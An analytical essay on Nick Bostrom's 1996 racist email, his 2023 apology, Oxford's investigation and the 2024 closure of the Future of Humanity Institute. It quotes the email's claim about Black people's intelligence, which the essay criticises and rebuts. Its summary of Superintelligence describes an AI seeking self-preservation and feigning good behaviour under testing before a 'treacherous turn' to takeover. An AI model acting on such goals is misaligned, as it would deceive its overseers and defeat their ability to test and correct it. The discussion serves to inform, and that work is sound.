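# Nick Bostrom's 2023 email apology, the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the standing of his work on AI risk

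## The book, its author and his institute before 2023

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who spent most of his career at the University of Oxford and became one of the most prominent academics to warn about advanced artificial intelligence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought the subject to general readers. From 2005 he also directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996, and in April 2024 the university closed the institute. Assessing whether the scandal and the closure changed how other people used and judged his work on AI risk requires knowing where that work stood beforehand, including how much doubt it already faced.

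### From an email list to an Oxford institute

In 1996, as a graduate student in London, Bostrom joined an email discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation. In the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) describes the members of this Extropians list as the libertarian wing of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities well beyond present limits. They hoped to end disease and even death through genetic modification, nanotechnology or moving minds into computers. They also wanted someone to build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom sent the 1996 email to this list. Two years later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic.

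His work on catastrophe grew out of the same hopes. Ough (2025) notes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom was already writing in 2001 about how nanotechnology and machine intelligence might prevent a transhuman future. He called such dangers existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes futures in which people survive but can never recover or advance.

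Existential risk matters especially to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. That view comes partly from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the larger moral difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts, because killing the last one percent would also end humanity's future. Toby Ord, a student of Parfit's, became a senior researcher at FHI and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members later worked at FHI or paid for its research.

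The institute began with a gift from James Martin, a futurist who had made his money in information technology. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. The fullest account of what followed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. By his account, FHI's purpose was to bring philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together on big questions about civilisation, and to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. Staff looked for neglected topics, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and then handed them on to others.

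In its early years FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for research on improving cognition. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and wound down most of its enhancement work. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014.

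### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The central argument runs in five steps.

1. Machine superintelligence is possible, and it may come this century. Bostrom surveyed expert opinion and concluded that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, though it might come much sooner or much later. Machines can then go further than people, because engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power.

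2. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine could be as clever as Einstein and want nothing except to count blades of grass. Greater intelligence therefore gives no guarantee of good values.

3. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, since some means help with nearly any goal. Bostrom names self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources.

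4. The passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence (the "takeoff") may be rapid. Bostrom treats the rate at which intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance, that is, the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. Past a certain point the machine itself supplies most of the effort, so each gain speeds up the next. A single project might then pull far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

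5. Catastrophe is therefore a serious risk by default. The first superintelligence could have the power to shape the future, a final goal that leaves out human welfare, and a reason to take the resources on which human life depends. "By default" here means unless its designers have found a way to prevent this in advance.

The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper that set out the two theses, Bostrom (2012) defines it narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting grass is a worthless way to spend eternity. Even if objective moral truths exist and move every fully rational agent who grasps them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The paper borrows Parfit's example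 of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational without being bad at planning.

This reply defends the orthogonality thesis by limiting it to the claim that a brilliant machine with a pointless or harmful goal is possible, without addressing how likely one is. Bostrom bases the likelihood on a separate engineering claim, that it is easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, than one with anything like human values. Someone who denies this engineering claim could accept the orthogonality thesis in full without accepting Bostrom's conclusion.

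Bostrom also qualifies the instrumental convergence thesis. He allows that an agent might change its own final goals to win the trust of trading partners, to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are, or to save the space needed to store a complicated set of them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the more basic point that the thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, since it says that certain means promote almost any goal, and philosophers have rival accounts.

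Bostrom argues that testing a machine before releasing it, the obvious practical answer to all five steps, would not expose harmful goals in a clever enough machine, because the machine would see that it had to behave well under test to be let out. It would show its real aims only once people could no longer stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn. This argument also makes it hard to say what evidence would ever reassure us, because if we should expect good behaviour from safe and dangerous machines alike, observing it does little to tell them apart.

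Much of the rest of the book is about the problem of control. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) maps the premises of the argument, with chapter references. Designers can limit what a machine is able to do, or they can shape its values. Bostrom relies mainly on shaping values, because limits are unreliable against a system that can get around them in ways no human has thought of.

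An early chapter on the possible routes to superintelligence discusses raising human intelligence by embryo selection, in which parents using IVF would choose among embryos based on genes associated with intelligence. The chapter also covers brain emulation and links between brains and computers, and Bostrom concludes that machines will overtake anything biology can offer. None of the five steps of the book's argument depends on embryo selection. Near the end of the book, Bostrom returns to human enhancement and considers whether smarter people would be better placed to solve the control problem before a superintelligence arrives.

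### Praise and doubt

The book sold far better than a dense work of philosophy usually does. Khatchadourian and the publisher have both called it a Times best-seller. The New York Times ranked it 17th among science books for August 2014, a narrower distinction than that label might suggest.

Recommendations from famous readers did more for the book's standing. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it in 2015. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, considered it better than anything else he had read about the dangers of AI. Bostrom also gave a briefing to a committee of the United Nations in October 2015.

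Khatchadourian writes that Parfit and Peter Singer had received the book as a work of importance. Later accounts repeat the phrase as if it were Parfit's own, but it is the magazine's. Parfit also knew Bostrom, who had lodged in his house in Oxford. Parfit's good opinion is still some evidence that moral philosophers considered the book, but it is weaker evidence than a signed review would be.

One such review came from Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged the book "by far the best work on these issues to date" and thought it had demolished the idea that people could safely ignore the subject. He found the chapters on policy abstract, with little to say about which technologies to speed up or slow down. He also gathered the main doubts about a rapid takeoff:

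- The economist Robin Hanson, himself an associate of FHI, argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills. There is no single place to improve it, so he saw no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world.
- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster, which weakens the link between effort and growth.
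- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that machines might hit a wall of complexity that also limits human minds. They would then know more than people without being vastly more intelligent.

If Hanson, Grace or Bengio was right, the fourth step fails or slows down, and there is much less reason to expect one machine to take over. Brundage thought that even then the book would remain useful as a guide to designing weaker systems safely.

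Other critics were blunter. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the whole debate was really about religion. Many AI researchers in 2015 thought the danger was implausible or a distraction from more immediate problems. Hostile judgements of *Superintelligence* after 2023 are therefore not in themselves evidence that the email did any damage.

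Bostrom was not the only source of these ideas, and people could already make the case for AI risk by citing others. Khatchadourian saw Bostrom's contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed at the margins of academia, and Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on instrumental convergence. By 2020 Ord had written *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for a wide audience, and a British prime minister quoted it at the United Nations.

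### Money and staff

FHI grew with the book's success. Sandberg lists its main sources of income:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3m |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2m |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m |
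| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m |

Musk's money reached FHI indirectly. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on safe AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, ran the grant programme. Musk explained the gift by citing an open letter in which leading AI researchers had called safety important. He may also have had the book in mind, but he did not mention it there. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom, the largest award of the round. FHI was to share the centre with Cambridge University. Open Philanthropy had also put $1,186,000 into the round. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) presented the institute's growth as a result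 of Bostrom's bestseller and cited the endorsements by Musk and Gates.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, offered a much larger grant for work on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) put the total at up to £13.3 million, with £6 million committed up front, and called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page gives up to £13,428,434 over three years. The foundation updated the grant five times between late 2018 and early 2021, which may explain the small difference. Both totals are maximums because part of the money was conditional on successful hiring. According to Sandberg, FHI never spent a large part of the grant because the faculty had little capacity to process new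 appointments and later stopped them.

At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, up from three salaried researchers and a director in its early years. Its largest team worked on AI governance. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and in 2021 the governance team left to form an independent organisation. FHI was therefore already shrinking when the email became public, so a fair comparison should use the institute in decline as its baseline rather than the high point of 2018 and 2019.

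## The 1996 email, the 2023 apology and Oxford's investigation

### The email and its first readers

Bostrom sent the email in August 1996, when he was 23 and studying at the London School of Economics. He was replying to David Musick, another member of the Extropians list, in a discussion about expressing oneself offensively. Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Offending People's Minds*, wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true.

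He then explained what he meant, writing that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity as a whole, and that IQ was closely related to what people ordinarily mean by smart and stupid. He said he might be wrong about the facts. He did not mention genes or propose any other cause.

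Bostrom then wrote that most people would take his sentence to mean that he hated Black people, and he spelled out that imagined meaning in the first person, with the slur in it. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and on that distinction he was mentioning the slur to report what others would hear. This defence covers only the slur, because he presented the sentence about stupidity as his own opinion.

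He ended by advising Musick that people outside the list might react badly to such talk. He urged caution because a plain speaker might suffer "some personal damage", but he also called it laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth". A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* was therefore only half right to describe the email as an edgy argument against being edgy.

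The sentence was poor even as a claim about evidence, because a gap between two groups' average test scores would not by itself show that one group was less intelligent, let alone why. Another forum member set out the usual objections in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*: cultural factors affect IQ scores, the international databases of scores are unreliable, and differences in environment explain gaps in attainment much better.

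Some readers objected almost at once. Sarah Marr (1996), in *Re: Offending People's Minds*, told Bostrom that "stupid" was too emotive a word for an objective statement, so he was not being objective. She also worried about the damage to Extropianism as a whole, but she did not address the claim about IQ.

Bostrom defended himself over the following days. Marr's second message quoted his answer that the word might lose its sting if people used it as though it had none. On 26 August Bostrom wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language" because other people let loaded words replace arguments. Four days later he was still explaining the original sentence. Forste (1996), in *Re: Offending peaople's minds*, quoted him asking whether a reader had mistaken a statement about Black people in general for one about every Black person. Forste did not object to unemotional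 claims about the statistics of human psychology, but warned that anyone who insisted on speaking in ways that others easily misunderstand would get into trouble.

### How the email became public

The messages stayed in an online archive for 26 years. Émile P. Torres came across the email in 2022 while preparing a series of articles on longtermism and eugenics. Torres, a writer on existential risk, had identified as a longtermist until about 2019 and then became a critic of the movement. Torres described the discovery in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. To check that the email was genuine, Torres wrote to everyone in the discussion, and one of them confirmed that Bostrom had written it. Torres also wrote to Bostrom's colleague Sandberg, who replied that it was probably authentic and then apparently told Bostrom.

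Bostrom decided to publish the email himself, with an apology. Torres says the email had been only background material for the planned article, and that the apology drew more public attention to it than the article might have. Torres's article came out on 23 January 2023, according to Truthdig, more than a week after the press began covering the story.

Sources disagree about when the apology reached the public. The document is dated 9 January 2023, and Ough says Sandberg posted it to Twitter that day on behalf of Bostrom, who does not use the site. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* says the apology appeared on Bostrom's website on 9 January and Sandberg's thread on 11 January. The later date for the thread is more likely. *A personal response* was written within days of the events and treats the two postings as separate, whereas Ough wrote more than a year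 later and may have assumed the tweet had the same date as the document. The later date also fits the press coverage, as Gault and Pearson (2023) reported the story for Vice on 12 January in *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*.

In his thread, as quoted by Truthdig, Sandberg wrote that the email did not match the views or behaviour of the man he had known for 25 years. He also suggested that it had become "significantly more offensive" as the culture changed. People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as shocking then. Marr's messages partly support their claim, because she objected at the time, on a list whose members tolerated a lot of provocation.

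### What Bostrom apologised for

Bostrom began *Apology for an Old Email*, which runs to about two pages, by writing that he had "caught wind" of somebody searching the archive for embarrassing material. He described the list as an unmoderated place where good ideas sat among silly and offensive ones, and he thought it would probably have been best if all of it had been forgotten. He said he was publishing the worst of his own contributions first because he feared that people would use selected passages in "smear campaigns". He then reproduced the passage with the slur uncensored, as The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* pointed out.

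Bostrom then called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive. He wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now", and that he rejected it "utterly". He said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it, and he apologised again without reservation. These are the strongest words in the document, but they apply to the email as a whole, and he did not say which of its statements he now thought false.

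On the question of his actual views, Bostrom first wrote that provocative styles of communication had a place, though not in this form. He then wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, including "sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He called this deeply unfair and said that people should not play it down. He said he had given many thousands of pounds over the years to organisations working on the problem and named six, including GiveDirectly, which gives money to people in poverty, the Black Health Alliance, and the Iodine Global Network, which works against iodine deficiency, a condition that can impair children's mental development.

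In this passage, Bostrom accepts that some groups end up with lower cognitive capacity than others and blames unjust conditions for it. He did not say which groups he meant. Readers could take him to be replacing his 1996 claim with one about the effects of deprivation, or to be keeping the original claim and adding an explanation.

His next paragraph made the second reading easier to accept. He asked whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, but declined to answer. He said that the question was outside his expertise and didn't particularly interest him, and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". (Epigenetic factors change how genes work without changing the genes themselves.) The 1996 email had not mentioned genes, so Bostrom was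 raising this question himself.

He also raised eugenics, which puzzled many readers because the email had not mentioned that either. According to Torres, Bostrom was anticipating the planned articles. Bostrom wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and that people had committed some of the worst atrocities of the 20th century in its name. He noted that bioethicists sometimes use the word far more broadly, to include letting parents who use IVF have their embryos screened for genetic conditions, which is established practice in Britain and the United States. He favoured some uses of eugenics in that broad sense and opposed others. He generally supported wide parental choice, including choices meant to prevent disease and some meant to enhance a child's abilities.

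The two senses of eugenics differ in who decides. The policies that gave eugenics its name included forced sterilisation by states, while Bostrom was defending decisions that parents make for themselves. His position was ordinary for an author who had published on enhancement for nearly twenty years, and he listed three of his papers and an edited book. But Gault and Pearson described the passage as a tangent, and a defence of genetic selection for enhancement was out of place in an apology for having called a race stupid.

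### The dispute over the apology

Torres argued that someone apologising should show that they understand why what they did was wrong or harmful, show sincere remorse, and take concrete steps to put things right. Torres thought Bostrom had failed badly by this standard, because he had shown almost no sign of understanding why his claim about intelligence was hurtful or mistaken, and he seemed more concerned with public relations than with what he had done.

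The text supports Torres on the first test. Bostrom condemned the email strongly, but mostly for its manner. He called it repulsive, idiotic and offensive without mentioning any effect it might have on Black readers. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quoted a Black philosophy student at Oxford who said it terrified her that someone who might have taught her, or taught her teachers, would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent.

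The third test is harder to apply. Bostrom had made concrete donations over many years, but these show what he cared about before anyone exposed him and cannot count as amends for the email. He announced no new steps. The language of his repudiation suggests remorse, but the defensive opening counts against him, and outsiders have little else to judge by. Torres also cited a line that Bostrom added to his website that month, complaining of distractions buzzing around people's ears "like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the mosquitoes to be Bostrom's critics, but admitted that this was an interpretation.

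The more serious charge is that Bostrom never withdrew the empirical claim. The Daily Beast noted in its first report that he had not explicitly apologised for the substance of his remarks about IQ. Torres found it hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believed white people were more intelligent than Black people, since he could easily have denied it.

The simplest answer to this charge is that Bostrom did deny the email's central claim when he said that the email misrepresented his views and that he rejected it utterly. It would be odd to read "utterly" as excluding the main point. He could also say that he apologised in 1996, rather than waiting until he was about to be exposed.

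Other defenders gave an answer that conflicts with the first. In the comments on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a Black Nigerian living in Britain wrote that Bostrom had not traded his real views for more acceptable ones, and that the apology had slightly raised the commenter's opinion of him. A commenter in the other thread thought Bostrom had apologised for his offensive wording because that was all he had to apologise for. Both agreed with Torres about what the apology had not retracted, but disagreed that this was a fault.

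Much of this argument was about the paragraph on genetics. Its defenders held that people should be free to say they do not know, especially about a subject outside their field. One of them argued in the *Linkpost* thread that opposition to racism should never depend on the answer to an empirical question about averages, because no finding would make racism acceptable. Critics answered that Bostrom had lost the right to stay out of the subject when he made claims about it in 1996. They also said that calling the matter an open debate, without having studied it, lent respectability to a claim that people had used to justify terrible things.

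The critics have the stronger argument, given the document's purpose. Bostrom was apologising for a confident statement about Black people's intelligence, and readers wanted to know above all whether he still believed it. An admission of ignorance, though reasonable in a seminar, did not tell them. He could have answered without taking any position on genetics, for example by writing that the evidence he relied on as a student did not justify what he had said. But his silence on the point is only weak evidence that he still held the belief in 2023, because he was worried about hostile quotation and writing in a hurry, and might well have failed to see which question mattered most.

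Torres offered further evidence from Bostrom's later work. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom had listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and so lower the intelligence of the species. He added that the trend might not continue, or that genetic engineering might offset it. Torres saw a racial implication, since white people had lower fertility than other groups at the time. Bostrom named no race in the passage, so the link was Torres's inference. A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the point about fertility and cited, among other old studies, one that compared the test scores of Black and white people. Torres also quoted an earlier paper on transhumanism in which Bostrom wrote that racism was unacceptable, but considered that statement at odds with the rest of the record.

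The messages of August 1996 are better evidence of what he believed at the time. The apology he says he made within 24 hours does not appear in his exchanges with Marr and Forste, and Ough reports it only as Bostrom's own account. By the timestamps, Bostrom was defending the word "stupid" about 22 hours after the original email, although one of the clocks must have been wrong, because Marr's first reply is dated before the email it answers. He could have apologised for the slur that day while still defending the adjective, but almost a week later he was still explaining his sentence about Black people. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that the email did not represent his views even in 1996, and it suggests that any apology he made that year was for the slur and not the claim.

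### The suspension and the finding

A university spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the university and the Faculty of Philosophy were still investigating the matter but condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed in the email. In its own statement on 13 January, the faculty said that it was committed to academic freedom and did not moderate its members' opinions, but that it had no room for hate speech. The Faculty Board rejected both the views and the language Bostrom had first used to express them.

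The board referred to views in the email and in the "recent apology", so its members evidently thought something in the apology also needed rejecting, though they did not say what. The chair of the board sent the statement to all philosophy students, told them where to find support, and said the faculty would develop its work against racism. The faculty also planned a meeting with students later in the term. The Black student Cherwell quoted was unconvinced and felt the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

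The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated him. Ough, the main source for the terms, reports that Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work connected with FHI until the process was over. He remained the institute's director in name. When his staff asked the university what would happen, they learned that this was a matter for the director, whom they could not ask. Ough does not give the date the suspension began. If it began soon after the apology, it lasted about seven months.

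The investigation's outcome, dated 10 August 2023, favoured Bostrom. He added quoted excerpts from it to the end of the apology on his website. The university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist", that it did not think he held racist views, and that it considered his January apology sincere. After an ellipsis, a second passage describes his apology, his acknowledgement of the distress he had caused and his appreciation of the time others had given to the process as genuine. The investigators were also encouraged that he had begun a "journey of deep and meaningful reflection". He returned to his duties.

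The finding answers part of Torres's criticism, though in a way that outsiders cannot check. Bostrom did not mention anyone's distress in the January apology, so he must have acknowledged it somewhere else, presumably during the investigation. The people who judged him had therefore heard more from him than the public had, which gives their opinion of his sincerity some weight. But they were acting for his employer, and no investigation can establish with certainty what someone privately believes.

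Oxford does not appear to have published the investigation's finding. The excerpts on Bostrom's website are addressed to him personally, and he or someone acting for him chose where to cut them. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the missing passage was a formality or a criticism. Oxford has not publicly disputed the quotation, and Ough reports that a university representative told Bostrom its opening words. When Ough later sent the university detailed questions about FHI, he received only the short statement it had already issued on the institute's closure.

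The excerpts leave out most of what a reader needs to assess the decision. They do not name the investigators, describe the evidence, or state which rule or standard of conduct the university applied. They neither mention a penalty nor rule one out. They also do not discuss whether the claim in the email was true or whether Bostrom had withdrawn it, although the university and the faculty had both publicly rejected his views in January.

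The investigators gave their opinion of what Bostrom believed about race and whether he meant his apology. Those opinions don't assess his scholarship, and someone could reach them, or the opposite ones, without having read *Superintelligence*.

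## Why the institute closed in April 2024

Oxford closed FHI about eight months after Bostrom returned to his duties. Effective Altruism Forum readers soon asked in *FHI has shut down yesterday* whether his personal controversies were partly to blame. Torres presented the email as the last straw in the Observer of 28 April 2024. Bostrom and Sandberg blamed the bureaucracy of the Faculty of Philosophy, while some of their former colleagues blamed Bostrom's management. One outside critic suspected the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had planned to give heavily to longtermist causes. These explanations could all be partly true, but they differ about when the trouble began.

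### From strained relations to closure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the faculty; several FHI staff later say relations worsened after he arrived |
| 2019 | FHI staff list threats to the institute, and many name "administrative headwinds" |
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's fundraising and hiring |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves the university; FHI moves into a building it shares with effective altruist organisations |
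| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns and criticises Bostrom's management |
| June 2022 | FHI's headcount is back at its 2017 level |
| Late 2022 | FTX collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the 1996 email and his apology |
| 2023, until August | Oxford suspends and investigates Bostrom |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| March 2024 | A university IT worker tells an FHI researcher that the institute is closing |
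| 16 April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

The hiring freeze was the turning point. Sandberg's history and the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website both attribute it to the faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university and dates it to late 2020. Neither body publicly gave its reasons at the time. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report for academic philosophers, noted in 2024 that the reasons were still unknown, and Timpson declined to comment when Ough approached him. Almost everything known about the faculty's motives therefore comes from people who worked at FHI.

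The freeze did so much damage because FHI employed researchers on contracts of two or three years, partly because dismissing anyone at the university was close to impossible. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of them. New recruits normally replaced those who left. Without them, an institute of 40 people that kept staff at that rate would shrink to about 12 within three years. This is only a rough guide, since FHI presumably tried to keep more people once it could not replace them. But Sandberg wrote in a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation, but the headcount still fell. By mid-2022, before the email became public, FHI was on course to run out of staff unless the freeze ended.

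The ban on fundraising puzzled outsiders more, since universities usually welcome money. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell called it extremely unusual and wondered about the reason for such hostility. Another participant replied that the ban was not fatal, because FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That figure looks like a guess. The commenter cited Sandberg's remark that much of the 2018 grant went unspent, but Open Philanthropy had made part of the grant conditional on hiring, so FHI may never have received the full sum. Even so, FHI had more money than it could use, so a shortage of funds cannot explain the closure. Nor can a general effort to cut costs during the pandemic, because a university trying to save money has no reason to stop an institute from raising its own funds.

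### What Oxford said

Oxford's public explanation was brief. In a statement sent to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that, after such consideration, "the decision was made to close" FHI. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field", but did not say who had made the decision or what was wrong with the existing structure.

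Bostrom told Ough that the university's reason was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He said he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

The denial fits the dates, but it is second-hand, and both Bostrom and the university had reasons to favour it. Bostrom would not want to be responsible for the closure of his own institute. The university would have struggled to justify closing FHI over the email, because the investigation had recently ended in his favour. The university did not contradict him, but this is weak evidence because it answered none of Ough's detailed questions.

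The point about capacity is easier to check. FHI did create a lot of administrative work, and much of it fell on a few exhausted people. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI had money to pay for more help, but the hiring freeze stood in the way, so the faculty was partly responsible for the shortage.

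According to Ough's later account, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab within four months of closing FHI, housed it in the Faculty of Philosophy, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The new lab may have needed much less from the faculty's administrators than FHI did. Still, the announcement suggests that the faculty probably objected to FHI as an organisation rather than to its subject.

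### The faculty's rules

Sandberg wrote of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom spoke of administrative headwinds, and Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* reports that he also spoke of a "pressure to conform".

There is good evidence of the bureaucracy. Carrick Flynn, one of FHI's administrators, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. His colleagues adopted "the Oxford" as a joke unit for that amount of work. Some delays had more serious consequences. In 2020 the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave arrived. A donor offered the money, but Kulveit dropped the expansion because the university would have found the donation too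 difficult to accept. Part of the difficulty was that he meant to spend it on outside software engineers.

Sandberg's examples of pressure to conform mostly concern whom FHI could employ. He says that the institute could almost never appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy, and that the insistence on conventional academic careers blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. In the early years, staff also wrote papers on less relevant subjects to satisfy funders and appointment panels. These constraints limited an interdisciplinary institute, but they do not amount to a faculty suppressing ideas it disliked.

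Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty wanted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other scholars would cite, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference helps explain why the faculty turned against an institute that brought in money and attention, which puzzled several people after the closure. If most of FHI's output counted for little by the faculty's standards, its growth gave the faculty more administrative work and not much that it wanted.

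However, slow administration alone cannot explain why relations broke down when they did. Oxford's procedures were already slow in 2005, and FHI grew under them for well over a decade. Sandberg also points to FHI's growth. He compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where odd creatures can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and had to enlarge it, which upset the neighbours.

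The dates are consistent with that account. Timpson became chair in 2018, the same year Open Philanthropy offered FHI the largest donation in the faculty's history. Relations may have worsened because the new chair was stricter, because FHI suddenly wanted to hire far more people than the faculty could process, or both. Bostrom remembers 2019 and 2020 as a time of "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures", and wishes he had closed FHI himself then. When FHI staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document in 2019, some named a hiring freeze.

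### FHI's own management

Several people who admired FHI thought it had brought much of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute's administration before leaving to run a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in handling the faculty was probably the largest single cause of the closure. He also disliked that FHI praised staff for working absurd hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary.

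The offences that Ough lists were small. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. None of this would justify closing an institute, but a faculty that repeatedly has to fix problems caused by people who seem to think its rules do not apply to them will have little goodwill left when they ask for an exception.

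Ó hÉigeartaigh had left years before the freeze, so he can't say directly what caused it. But his evidence shows that relations were already poor long before Timpson became chair, and that somebody could improve them. He believes he partly repaired FHI's relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a while.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, gave his reasons for resigning in an August 2021 letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to FHI staff and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who made little effort to communicate with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. The letter is better evidence than most of what people said after the closure, because Cotton-Barratt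 was trying to help FHI improve and was not writing for the public.

Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter after the freeze had begun, so it cannot have caused the freeze, though it may have prolonged it. Someone passed the letter to the faculty without his involvement, which Bostrom said "set us back administratively by about a year". FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. This failed, and staff told Ough that Oxford took it badly.

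Sandberg accepts part of the criticism. He wrote that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He added that it had made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university and had "somewhat failed" to reorganise itself as it grew. These admissions are more credible because he was loyal to FHI and was writing its official history.

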